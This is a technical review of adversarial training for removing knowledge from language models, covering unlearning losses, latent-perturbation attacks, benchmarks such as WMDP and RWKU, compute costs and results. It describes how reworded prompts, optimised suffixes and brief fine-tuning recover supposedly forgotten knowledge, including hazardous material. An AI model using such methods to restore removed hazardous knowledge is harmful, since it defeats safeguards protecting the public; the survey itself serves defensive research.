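# Capability and compute costs of adversarial training in language model unlearning

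## How an adversary enters an unlearning objective, and how damage is measured

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. In a large language model, that knowledge may be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or technical material that would help someone build a weapon. Most methods fine-tune the model, continuing its training briefly with an objective meant to remove the unwanted knowledge, because retraining from scratch without the offending texts is far too expensive. Some of these methods add an adversary, which searches at every training step for a disturbance that brings the knowledge back, so that the model learns to resist it. The search takes extra computation and may also weaken the model's general ability, fluency, or harmless knowledge close to the forgotten topic.

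### The ordinary objective

Two collections of text define an unlearning task. The forget set holds the texts whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds texts on which behaviour should stay the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the ideal: the model should end up behaving like one trained on the retain set alone. For knowledge absorbed in pretraining nobody has such a model to copy, so training minimises a sum of two losses. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write it as

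$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for the weight that retention carries against forgetting. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is often the usual prediction loss on retain text. Another common choice is the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities have drifted. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss $\ell_f$. Three of them recur throughout the literature, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) still takes them as its representative methods.

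Gradient ascent (GA) raises a language model's prediction loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $y$ after text $x$. This loss has no upper bound. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the gradient does not shrink even for examples the model has already forgotten, so the weights keep changing. In language models they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops quickly and the output turns to gibberish.

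Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It compares the model with a frozen copy $\pi_{ref}$ and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the probability of the forget text falls far below its original value. Forgotten examples therefore stop pushing. As $\beta$ approaches zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into GA. In a logistic regression model, the distance travelled from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA and only with its logarithm under NPO.

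Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output alone and works inside the network. Each layer of a language model turns the text into activations, a vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed RMU for hazardous knowledge. The method draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ once, and trains the model so that the activations of forget texts at one layer land on a multiple of it:

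$$\|M_\theta(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|M_\theta(x_r) - M_{frozen}(x_r)\|_2^2$$

The second term keeps the activations of retain texts close to their original values. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that the first term lowers the model's confidence in its next token, causing it to give wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU itself therefore causes some loss of fluency on the forgotten topic, even before an adversary is added.

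### Why researchers added an adversary

Changing the wording of a question could still bring back knowledge that these methods had apparently removed. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, give the example of a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling. It cannot answer when a user asks who wrote Harry Potter, but names her when asked who created the world of Diagon Alley and the Forbidden Forest. They then automated the attack on models that had unlearned famous people with NPO. They optimised a string of tokens to append to each question, and report that this recovered the knowledge in 55.2% of questions. Strings optimised on the original model, without access to the unlearned one, worked almost as well.

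Slight retraining has a similar effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examined RMU and LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data restored the hazardous abilities. Simple changes to the prompt also raised accuracy by up to 1750%. This is a relative increase, so the starting accuracy must have been about 5% or less. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that other researchers had trained on generic rewritings of the Harry Potter books to make it forget them. Putting the first lines of the first book in the prompt brought back some of the knowledge, and fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought the model close to its original level.

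Li and colleagues ran an automated search for a prompt suffix that would break an RMU model, but the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the same search succeeded against the original model in under 50. They tried only two prompts and regarded the experiment as qualitative. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, concludes that none of the method families it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. If fine-tuning mostly suppresses knowledge, one remedy is to search for the suppressed knowledge during training and suppress it again wherever it appears.

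### The min-max objective and one training step

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, and Yuan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same construction. Both groups split the model at a perturbation layer, with $f_\theta$ for the computation up to it and $g_\theta$ for the rest, and add a latent perturbation $\delta$ to the activations in between. The inner adversary looks for the $\delta$ that makes the forget text most likely, within a norm budget $\epsilon$ that limits its length:

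$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; -\log P\big(y_f \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_f)+\delta)\big)$$

The outer step then updates the weights against that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_f)+\delta^{*}),\, y_f\big) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Training under latent perturbations in general goes by the name latent adversarial training (LAT). The inner problem has no exact solution that anyone could compute for a language model, so both groups approximate it by gradient steps. Sheshadri and colleagues name their procedure projected gradient descent. One training step runs like this:

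1. Pass a batch of forget text through the layers up to the perturbation layer, and add a small random $\delta$ to the activations there.
2. With the weights frozen, compute the prediction loss on the forget text and its gradient with respect to $\delta$. Move $\delta$ a little way downhill, so that the forget text becomes more likely.
3. If $\delta$ has grown longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection. Repeat the move and the projection until the adversary has taken $K$ attack steps, each of which needs further computation through the network.
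4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and compute the forget loss with the perturbation in place.
5. Compute the retain loss on retain text without any perturbation, add the two losses, and update the weights once.

Each batch gets a new $\delta$. Yuan and colleagues took six attack steps at layer 4. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best RMU results by perturbing the activations immediately before the layer that RMU trains, and both groups found that the choice of layer matters.

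Because the retain text in step 5 passes through an unperturbed model, the training signal that protects benign behaviour is the same kind as in ordinary unlearning. Any additional damage must therefore come from the larger or different weight changes needed to reduce the forget loss under attack. Sheshadri and colleagues' appendix is slightly unclear about the retain term. Their equations for GA leave the perturbation out of it, but the prose could mean that the perturbation stays in for general encyclopedia text and is dropped only for a further set of instruction-following examples.

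The term "min-max" describes GA with an adversary exactly, because the adversary lowers the prediction loss on the forget text and the outer step raises it. The term fits RMU more loosely, because the adversary still lowers the prediction loss but the outer step moves the perturbed activations closer to the random vector, so the two steps optimize different quantities.

The label GA also covers two different losses. Yuan and colleagues use the plain version, which puts no limit on how far the loss can rise. Sheshadri and colleagues minimise $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the forget token. This loss levels off at zero as $p$ falls, so it avoids the unlimited rise that Zhang and colleagues blame for collapse. A GA result from one group may therefore not hold for the other group's loss. A smaller problem is that the NPO formula Yuan and colleagues print has prediction losses where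 the original has probabilities, which leaves it with no lower bound. They cite the original paper, so they probably ran the standard loss.

### Which adversary, and where it acts

Sheshadri and colleagues distinguish targeted from untargeted adversaries. An untargeted adversary pushes the model away from the desired behaviour, in whatever direction raises the training loss. A targeted one pulls the model towards a specific unwanted output $\tilde{y}$. In unlearning, that output is the forget text, so the search in steps 1 to 3 is targeted. With RMU, for example, an untargeted adversary would move activations away from the random vector whether or not this restored any knowledge, and the model would then train against many disturbances of no interest to an attacker.

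An adversary could also rewrite the prompt, as a real user would, but prompts consist of discrete tokens and searching through them is slow. Yuan and colleagues justify perturbing activations instead by arguing that any adversarial prompt must change the activations, so training against changes in the activations also covers prompts. However, a vector within the norm budget may not correspond to any prompt that someone could type, and training a model to resist it may sacrifice benign behaviour for unnecessary protection. A larger budget makes this more likely.

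Attackers with a copy of the model can change its weights by fine-tuning. The latent adversary does not search over weight changes, so any resistance to fine-tuning must be a by-product. Other methods do search over weight changes.

### What the measures can detect

Isolating the effect of the adversary requires comparing the same unlearning method with and without it, all else held equal. The effects this comparison can detect depend on the test used.

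Most groups check general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues add AGIEval, which takes its questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance tests. Both would detect a broad loss of knowledge or reasoning, but they are much weaker at detecting narrow losses. MMLU includes virology and computer security, two subjects close to the usual forget topics. If a model lost 30 points on each and nothing elsewhere, the plain average over subjects would fall by about one point. Multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of writing ability. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest value as the model's answer, so a model can score well without being able to write a sentence. Fan and colleagues add free-form questions for this reason.

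WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and a preprint has 4,157. Experts wrote them to be close to dangerous material without containing it. Each question has four options, so unlearning aims for the 25% expected from guessing on the biology and cyber parts. The forget texts are papers and technical documents, so a low score shows that forgetting has carried over to a different format, but not that the knowledge is gone. A model whose output has broken down also scores about 25%, and a score far below that would suggest that the model still recognises the right option and avoids it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes the test stricter by reporting the highest accuracy across several jailbreak prompts and by adding questions on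 the boundary of the forgotten topic.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) is the benchmark that most directly measures neighbour knowledge, the benign facts close to the forgotten topic. It covers 200 famous people, with 13,131 questions about the people to forget and 11,379 about related matters that should survive (*RWKU*, 2024). More than half of the forget questions are adversarial, written to get round the unlearning. Answers are free text, and the usual score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer that reappears in order in the model's output. A correct answer that is worded differently can score low. Gibberish can also score low, so it is hard to tell whether the model is giving fluent wrong answers or has collapsed. To distinguish the two, users of RWKU look at its separate scores for fluency, reasoning, truthfulness and factual recall.

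Papers also run RWKU differently. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes one person at a time and averages the results over ten people. *RepSelect* (2026) removes ten people at once and uses the next ten in the list both as its retain set and for its neighbour questions. Knowledge about neighbours should survive more easily when they are in the retain set than when training never touches them, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

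TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on facts the model can't have known beforehand, because they are invented. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts are new, they can also train a second model that never saw the removed authors, for comparison. The score for forgetting is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though strictly it means only that the test found no clear difference. MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books, also starts by fine-tuning the model on the material. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone substantially reduces general ability on both benchmarks, so TOFU and MUSE are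 poorly suited to measuring a small further loss from the adversary.

The relearning test measures the robustness that training against an adversary is supposed to provide. Sheshadri and colleagues take two examples from the forget set, train the unlearned model on that one batch for up to 20 iterations, and report the highest WMDP score among the checkpoints at 5, 10 and 20. Two examples can hardly teach the answers to a broad set of questions, so a large increase suggests that the model still had the knowledge. This inference is weaker when the attacker has more data. *RepSelect* gives its attacker 400 of the 801 forget passages, and Fan and colleagues fine-tune on forget text for 100 steps, so some of the recovery in either case could be new learning. Fan and colleagues also fine-tune on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics, whose data cannot supply the forgotten facts.

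High robustness can be a symptom of damage. Fan and colleagues found that some unlearning methods held up well against jailbreak prompts, and suggested that this was because the models had partly lost the ability to generate text.

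## Training cost: passes counted and running times measured

The adversary runs its search on the same network that the outer step trains. The compute it uses therefore depends mainly on how many passes it makes and how many layers each pass goes through, and both are easy to count. Running times also depend on hardware, batch sizes and code, so they vary more between research groups.

### The cost of one training step

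A forward pass carries text through the network from input to output. A backward pass works back from the loss towards the input, computing gradients. It does about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because each layer needs one gradient for its input activations and another for its weights. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses the usual approximation of $2ND$ operations for a forward pass and $4ND$ for a backward pass, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. If a forward pass takes $F$ operations, a full backward pass takes $2F$, and a backward pass that computes gradients only for the activations takes $F$.

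An ordinary unlearning step makes one forward and one full backward pass on each of two batches, a forget batch and a retain batch. If the batches are the same size, this comes to $6F$.

An attack step is cheaper. The weights are frozen during the search, so the adversary needs no gradients for them. It also enters at the perturbation layer, layer $l$ of $L$, and the layers below produce the same activations every time. A program can compute these once, keep them in memory, and use them again in the outer step. Each attack step then crosses only the upper part of the network, once forwards and once backwards, and $K$ attack steps cost $2KF(1-l/L)$. Relative to an ordinary step, the total is

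$$\frac{6F + 2KF(1-l/L)}{6F} = 1 + \frac{K}{3}\left(1-\frac{l}{L}\right)$$

Yuan and colleagues took six attack steps at layer 4 of a 32-layer model. These add $10.5F$, so a training step takes 2.75 times as much compute as an ordinary one. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a latent adversary with a penalty on updates in which forgetting and retention pull in opposite directions. It takes four attack steps at layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model, also with 32 layers. These add $5.5F$, so a training step takes 1.9 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

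A count of operations supports the figure of $2F$ for an attack step that crosses the whole network, though it comes from image models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counted the operations in adversarial training with ten attack steps per update, each starting from the input image. One update took as much computation as 27 forward passes, against about 3 for ordinary training. The attack steps accounted for about 20 of the 27, or about two per step. Most of the rest went into a loss that compares the model's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one.

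The formula assumes that the program avoids unnecessary computation. If it reruns the whole forward pass at every attack step, the added compute rises to $KF(2-l/L)$. If it also computes and discards the weight gradients at every attack step, the added compute is $3KF$, regardless of where the adversary acts.

| Implementation | K = 6, layer 4 of 32 | K = 4, layer 10 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers cached, no weight gradients | 2.75 | 1.92 |
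| Whole forward pass at every attack step | 2.88 | 2.13 |
| Whole forward and full backward pass at every attack step | 4.00 | 3.00 |

*Cost of one training step with the adversary, as a multiple of the cost without it.*

Caching saves little when the perturbation layer is near the input, since there are few layers to skip. Switching off the weight gradients saves much more. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the simplest rule, that $T$ attack steps multiply the compute for training by $T+1$. For the two settings in the table, the multipliers would be 7 and 5. The rule assumes that the adversary attacks every batch, but in unlearning it does not attack the retain batch, which accounts for half of the compute in ordinary training.

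An attack increases training compute by a smaller factor when training also includes a retain batch, as *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) shows. In that paper, models are trained to refuse harmful requests while an adversary perturbs the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The paper states that ten attack steps lengthen training by an order of magnitude, but its formulas for the number of passes give smaller increases. The attack multiplies the passes by 2.1 in the algorithm that trains mostly on benign text, and by 6 in the one that uses no benign text. Plain GA without a retain loss is like the second algorithm. Its ordinary step takes $3F$, and six attack steps at layer 4 multiply that by 4.5.

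Fine-tuning with LoRA also raises the ratio. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the ordinary backward pass no longer computes gradients for the large weight matrices and takes little more compute than $F$. The ordinary step falls to about $4F$ while the adversary takes as much compute as before, so the ratios in the two worked cases rise to about 3.6 and 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA for GA both with and without the adversary.

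They often perturbed four layers at once. This need not add passes, because a single backward pass yields the gradients at all four, but the lowest perturbed layer then determines $l$. Reusing a perturbation across training steps would save more compute. In their Harry Potter experiment, they trained on each batch for four steps. If they used one perturbation for all four, the search would take a quarter as much compute per update, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did.

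### Why RMU pays relatively more

GA and NPO need the model's predictions, so their ordinary steps run through the whole network. RMU needs only the activations at one early layer. In the usual setting for a 7-billion-parameter model, this is layer 7, and RMU trains layers 5, 6 and 7. The forward pass can therefore stop at layer 7, and the backward pass has to cover only the three trained layers. Together, the two passes take at most $13/32$ of $F$ for the forget batch. The retain batch takes the same compute, plus $7/32$ of $F$ to obtain the frozen model's activations for comparison. The whole step takes about $1.03F$, roughly a sixth of an ordinary GA step.

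The adversary's search can't save compute in this way, because it needs predictions from the last layer. If the adversary acts just before layer 7, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' best RMU runs, and takes six attack steps, the search uses $9.75F$ of compute. The complete training step then uses about $10.8F$, or ten times as much as RMU alone. Adding the same adversary to a GA step with a retain batch multiplies that step's compute by only 2.6.

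The gap may be smaller in practice. If a program runs the whole network and only reads off the activations at layer 7, an ordinary RMU step takes about $3.4F$, and the adversary multiplies that by 3.9. The ratio is larger for RMU because its ordinary step takes less compute, and the adversary adds about the same amount of compute to both methods.

### Memory and the frozen reference model

The perturbation takes almost no memory. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) trains on batches of four texts with up to 500 tokens each. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, the perturbation for one batch has up to 8.2 million entries, which take about 16 megabytes at 16 bits per number. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 gigabytes at the same precision.

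Backward passes need more memory, because the program must store the intermediate results of every layer the gradient crosses. For GA and NPO, the outer step already does this for the whole network. The attack steps run one after another and can release their memory each time, so the peak should hardly rise. RMU is again the exception. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* updates only three layers to save memory, and an ordinary RMU step needs intermediate results only for those three. The adversary needs them for all 26 layers from the seventh upwards. RMU still saves memory on gradients and optimiser state for the trained weights, but the memory for intermediate results grows almost ninefold.

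Gradient checkpointing saves memory but takes more time, because it discards intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method based on two-level optimisation, uses this technique. Each backward pass then requires roughly one more forward pass over the layers it crosses. This raises the compute for an ordinary step to $8F$ and for an attack step to $3F(1-l/L)$. With six attack steps at layer 4, the total is about 3.0 times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with 2.75 times without checkpointing.

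NPO and a KL retain loss each add one forward pass through the frozen copy of the original model, so a method that uses both requires $8F$ per step without an adversary. Because this baseline is higher, the adversary adds proportionally less compute, and the multipliers in the two worked cases drop to about 2.3 and 1.7.

A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes another 14 gigabytes of memory. LoRA can avoid the second copy because the program can switch off the added matrices to recover the original model. NPO can avoid it too, since it needs only the original probability of each forget text, which the program can compute once before training and store. Storing the original probabilities is less practical for a KL loss, which compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

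Stored reference values remain valid during adversarial training only if the frozen reference model never receives the perturbation. In preference training, whose loss resembles NPO's, Xhonneux and colleagues left the perturbation out of the reference model because including it made training unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues' formula for preference training also leaves it out. With this design, the adversary adds no passes through the reference model.

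### The 9-fold, 6,558-fold and 36-fold figures

The best-known compute figures for latent adversarial training come from jailbreak training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, rather than from unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes in several versions of refusal training for Llama-2-7B-chat. Training with latent attacks, which perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, took 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training. Perturbing only the embeddings also took 9 times as many, as one would expect if a single search optimises all the perturbations together.

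R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) takes 6,558 times as many passes as plain training, by one count. It trains the model against attacks on the prompt instead of attacks on activations. The adversary searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. Each attack step uses one gradient to propose 512 changes to the string, then tests each change in a separate forward pass. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for the five attack steps that R2D2 spends on one example, compared with 10 of each for their own embedding attack.

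They calculate that R2D2 takes 165,632,000 passes over a full run of 2,000 updates, more than 99% of them for the search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) measured the compute used by a related version that keeps a growing pool of adversarial prompts, counting arithmetic operations instead of passes. On all three models tested, training the model accounted for less than 3% of the operations, and the search accounted for the rest.

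The number of attack steps Sheshadri and colleagues used should follow from the 9-fold figure, since they say they used Xhonneux and colleagues' counting method. Under that method, plain refusal training makes two forward and two backward passes per harmful request, one of each to encourage the refusal and one of each to discourage the harmful answer. Each attack step adds one forward and one backward pass. With $K$ attack steps, the ratio of adversarial to plain training passes is therefore $(4+2K)/4$, which equals 9 when $K=16$.

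Sixteen attack steps fit the published ratio of 9, but so do other step counts under different assumptions. The attack loss that Sheshadri and colleagues print covers both the harmful answer and the refusal, so each attack step could count as four passes, and 8 steps would then give the same ratio. If an attack step takes two passes but the count includes one benign text per harmful request, it takes 24 steps to reach 9.

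A 9-fold increase in passes is also a smaller increase in arithmetic, because the count weights all passes equally, although a full backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as one for activations only. With 16 attack steps from the embeddings upwards, the search takes $32F$ and plain refusal training $6F$, so adding the search multiplies the arithmetic by about 6.3. In unlearning, 16 attack steps at layer 4, with a retain batch of equal size, would multiply the arithmetic of a training step by 5.7. The 9-fold figure therefore probably overstates the increase for an efficient unlearning program, except for RMU.

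Sheshadri and colleagues also found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as the latent version, although it used about 730 times as many passes. They note that their pass count ignores parallel processing. R2D2's 512 candidate strings do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them together in much less time than separate passes would take, while latent attack steps must run one after another. The different mix of forward and backward passes explains little of the gap between the two ratios. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, and even if every backward pass in latent training took $2F$, this would account for a factor of only 1.5. They ran R2D2 on eight GPUs, which shortens the running time but does not reduce GPU-hours.

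Batching may not explain the whole difference, however. Xhonneux and colleagues timed a single update of each method on one A100 GPU and got 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for their own continuous-attack method. The R2D2 update took 490 times as long but used only 276 times as many passes, so each R2D2 pass took longer on average, whereas efficient batching would have made it shorter.

At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all their training runs finished in under 12 hours, which is at most 96 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. Their R2D2 run must have had far fewer than 2,000 updates or taken much less time per update. If they counted passes for a full run but timed a shorter one, this would also widen the gap between the two ratios. The 12-hour limit also implies that the latent version took less than 2.7 hours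 on its single GPU.

For someone choosing an unlearning method, the comparison with R2D2 mostly confirms that searching through activations takes far less compute than searching through prompts. Whether an adversary is worth using at all depends instead on the smaller ratio between the compute used by latent training and by the plain method.

### Running times in unlearning papers

Several unlearning papers report training times. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) timed the unlearning phase on a single A800 GPU. GA took 24 minutes, NPO 16, RMU 9, and the paper's own method, which works on one block of layers at a time, 17. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used LoRA on smaller RTX 4090 cards and reports about 8 minutes for GA and 15 for NPO, per model and unlearning target. Neither set of timings includes a method that uses a latent adversary.

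The two lists differ on whether GA or NPO is faster. GA needs fewer passes per step because NPO also uses the frozen reference model, but going by pass counts, NPO should take at most 1.5 times as long for the same number of updates. In one paper it took 1.9 times as long, and in the other it finished before GA. Differences in the number of updates, batch size or handling of the reference model can evidently outweigh the number of passes per step. A two- or threefold increase from adding an adversary would therefore be hard to detect by comparing times across papers. RMU's short running time is consistent with how little compute its training step needs, though the number of updates may also have contributed.

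The absolute amounts of compute are small. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* counts 7.5 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. With 2,000 tokens per batch, one forward pass ($F$) takes $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and 500 ordinary steps of $6F$ take $9 \times 10^{16}$. An A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 12 minutes, in line with the measured times. An adversary that raises the computation per step by a factor of 2.75 would extend the run to about 33 minutes.

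*BLADE* reports training cost in more detail than most papers, listing average training minutes and peak GPU memory for its own method and every baseline on six benchmarks, all run on one H100 GPU. Readers can check whether a method that needs few passes also saves time, and whether it uses more memory to do so.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use a latent adversary and list the extra computation as a limitation of their method, but they give no running times. Their hardware description does not help estimate them, since the main text mentions four A800 GPUs and the appendix mentions one.

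The estimate of 1.9 times for their setting is also uncertain. As they write it, the penalty on conflicting updates depends on the gradients of the forget and retain losses. Training on it requires differentiating those gradients again, so their ordinary step should require more than $6F$, and the adversary should add a smaller fraction to it. The adversary is also off during the first of five epochs and whenever a gate disables it, which lowers the average to 1.7 times or less.

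Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, designed their adversary to avoid a compute-heavy inner loop. They train a probe, a small classifier that distinguishes forget text from retain text by the activations at one layer of the original model. The adversary perturbs those activations to mislead the probe. It treats the probe's loss as linear near the starting point. Under that approximation, the worst perturbation within the budget moves every activation by the full amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the adversary can compute it without a step-by-step search.

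The gradient passes only through the probe, so this attack adds no pass through the language model. Once trained, the probe stays fixed and supplies part of the forget loss during unlearning. Yan and colleagues describe the overhead as low. The attack takes less computation partly because the adversary only has to fool a small classifier, which is easier than making the model produce the forgotten text. Their method also has a second stage that perturbs the weights, which adds further computation.

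### The cost of finding settings that work

These figures are each for a single run with settings already chosen. Choosing the settings takes many runs, even without an adversary. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found RMU very sensitive to its settings on Llama-3-8B. Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. The search covered five training lengths and the layer to modify, listed as "[3, 17]". That could mean two layers or a range of fifteen, so the search took either 10 or 75 runs.

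*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) searched over the learning rate, the retain weight and $\beta$ for NPO. For variants of NPO that perturb the weights, it also searched over the size of the perturbation, across a 100-fold range. It gives the ranges but not the number of values tried. With three values per setting, trying every combination would take 27 runs for NPO and 81 for a variant that perturbs the weights.

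A latent adversary adds at least four settings: the perturbation layer, the norm budget, the number of attack steps and the size of each step. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a norm budget in every experiment. They describe latent adversarial training as hard to configure, and report that the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size all influenced the results. For RMU, they had to choose the layers where the adversary acts, the layers to train, and the layer where activations are matched to the random vector. They kept the last two at their original values to limit the search. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested different layers and numbers of attack steps, and also ran a grid search for their gate's threshold.

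Settings can't always be chosen one at a time. When Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack one layer earlier, to two layers before the layer where RMU matches activations, they had to use a smaller norm budget because otherwise the adversary stopped the model from unlearning. Each candidate layer may therefore need its own search for a budget.

The best value may not carry over between unlearning methods either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* adds random noise to activations instead of an optimised perturbation, and tests ten noise levels. The best level was 0.03 for RMU, 0.08 for an adaptive version of RMU, and 0.09 for a third related method. Each run took little compute because random noise needs no attack steps. Searching for an adversary's budget takes just as many runs, and each one also has to compute the inner loop.

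The adversary thus increases both the computation per run and the number of runs, and the two increases multiply. Trying three perturbation layers with five norm budgets each takes 15 runs. At roughly 2.75 times the computation of an ordinary run, these equal about 41 ordinary runs, for a single choice of learning rate and retain weight. If an ordinary run takes 12 minutes, as estimated above, the search would take around 8 GPU-hours, while the adversary would add about 20 minutes to the final run. Each candidate model also has to be benchmarked, which takes about the same computation whether or not training included an adversary.

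Published totals indicate how much computation researchers use beyond the final training run. At 3.2 seconds per update, one 780-update run of Xhonneux and colleagues' main algorithm takes about 42 minutes, but their experiments used at least 1,904 GPU-hours. That total covers several models and two algorithms, and probably includes a lot of evaluation, which they describe as especially computationally demanding. Even so, they did not search thoroughly for the best settings, and they expect that better settings alone would considerably improve the balance between robustness and general ability. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* reports more than 500 GPU-hours for all its training runs, excluding evaluation, and uses the same configuration for most settings. *BLADE* reports about 450 GPU-hours for training and evaluation together, excluding failed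 attempts and parameter sweeps.

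## General benchmark scores with and without the adversary

In 2024, two groups published paired comparisons of unlearning with and without an adversary. These early results are for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the more recent experiments discussed below use models of about the same size.

### Gradient ascent and RMU on Zephyr-7B

Sheshadri and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's technical documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They ran GA and RMU with and without the adversary and averaged each result over three runs. The original model scored 59.9% on MMLU and 39.5% on AGIEval.

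With RMU, adding the adversary lowered benchmark scores slightly. Unlearning alone lowered MMLU by 0.7 points to 59.2%, and adding the adversary lowered it by another 1.2 points to 58.0%. AGIEval fell by 3.7 points to 35.8% with unlearning alone, and by another 2.1 points to 33.7% with the adversary.

With GA, adding the adversary raised the scores instead. Plain GA lowered MMLU by 11.9 points to 48.0%, about a third of the way from the original score to guessing. With the adversary, the model scored 56.6%, 8.6 points higher than with plain GA. AGIEval was also slightly higher with the adversary, at 32.1% against 30.2%.

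It is surprising that a harder training task protects general ability. Sheshadri and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that latent attacks help training remove the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour. This might explain the result, because a better-targeted update would disturb the rest of the model less. They regard the hypothesis as supported but not confirmed.

The two GA runs may also have differed in ways other than the adversary. To stabilise training, the group mixed in batches from Alpaca, a set of general instruction-following examples, but they do not make clear whether plain GA received these too. They also tuned a norm budget for the adversarial version, a setting that plain GA does not have.

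Even with the adversary, GA scored lower than plain RMU on both benchmarks, and it needs more compute. Switching from GA to RMU would therefore protect general ability more than adding an adversary to GA.

### Scores before and after relearning

The same experiment also measured the benefit of using the adversary. The table gives WMDP accuracy directly after unlearning and again after the relearning test on two forget examples. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

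| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
| GA with adversary | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU with adversary | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

*WMDP accuracy in per cent, from Sheshadri and colleagues. Lower scores mean less hazardous knowledge.*

Sheshadri and colleagues summarise these results as the share of lost accuracy that relearning recovered. Averaged over both methods and both topics, this share was 74.7% without the adversary and 59.9% with it. Adding the adversary lowered the share from about 97% to 78% for GA and from about 52% to 42% for RMU, so RMU resisted relearning better without an adversary than GA did with one.

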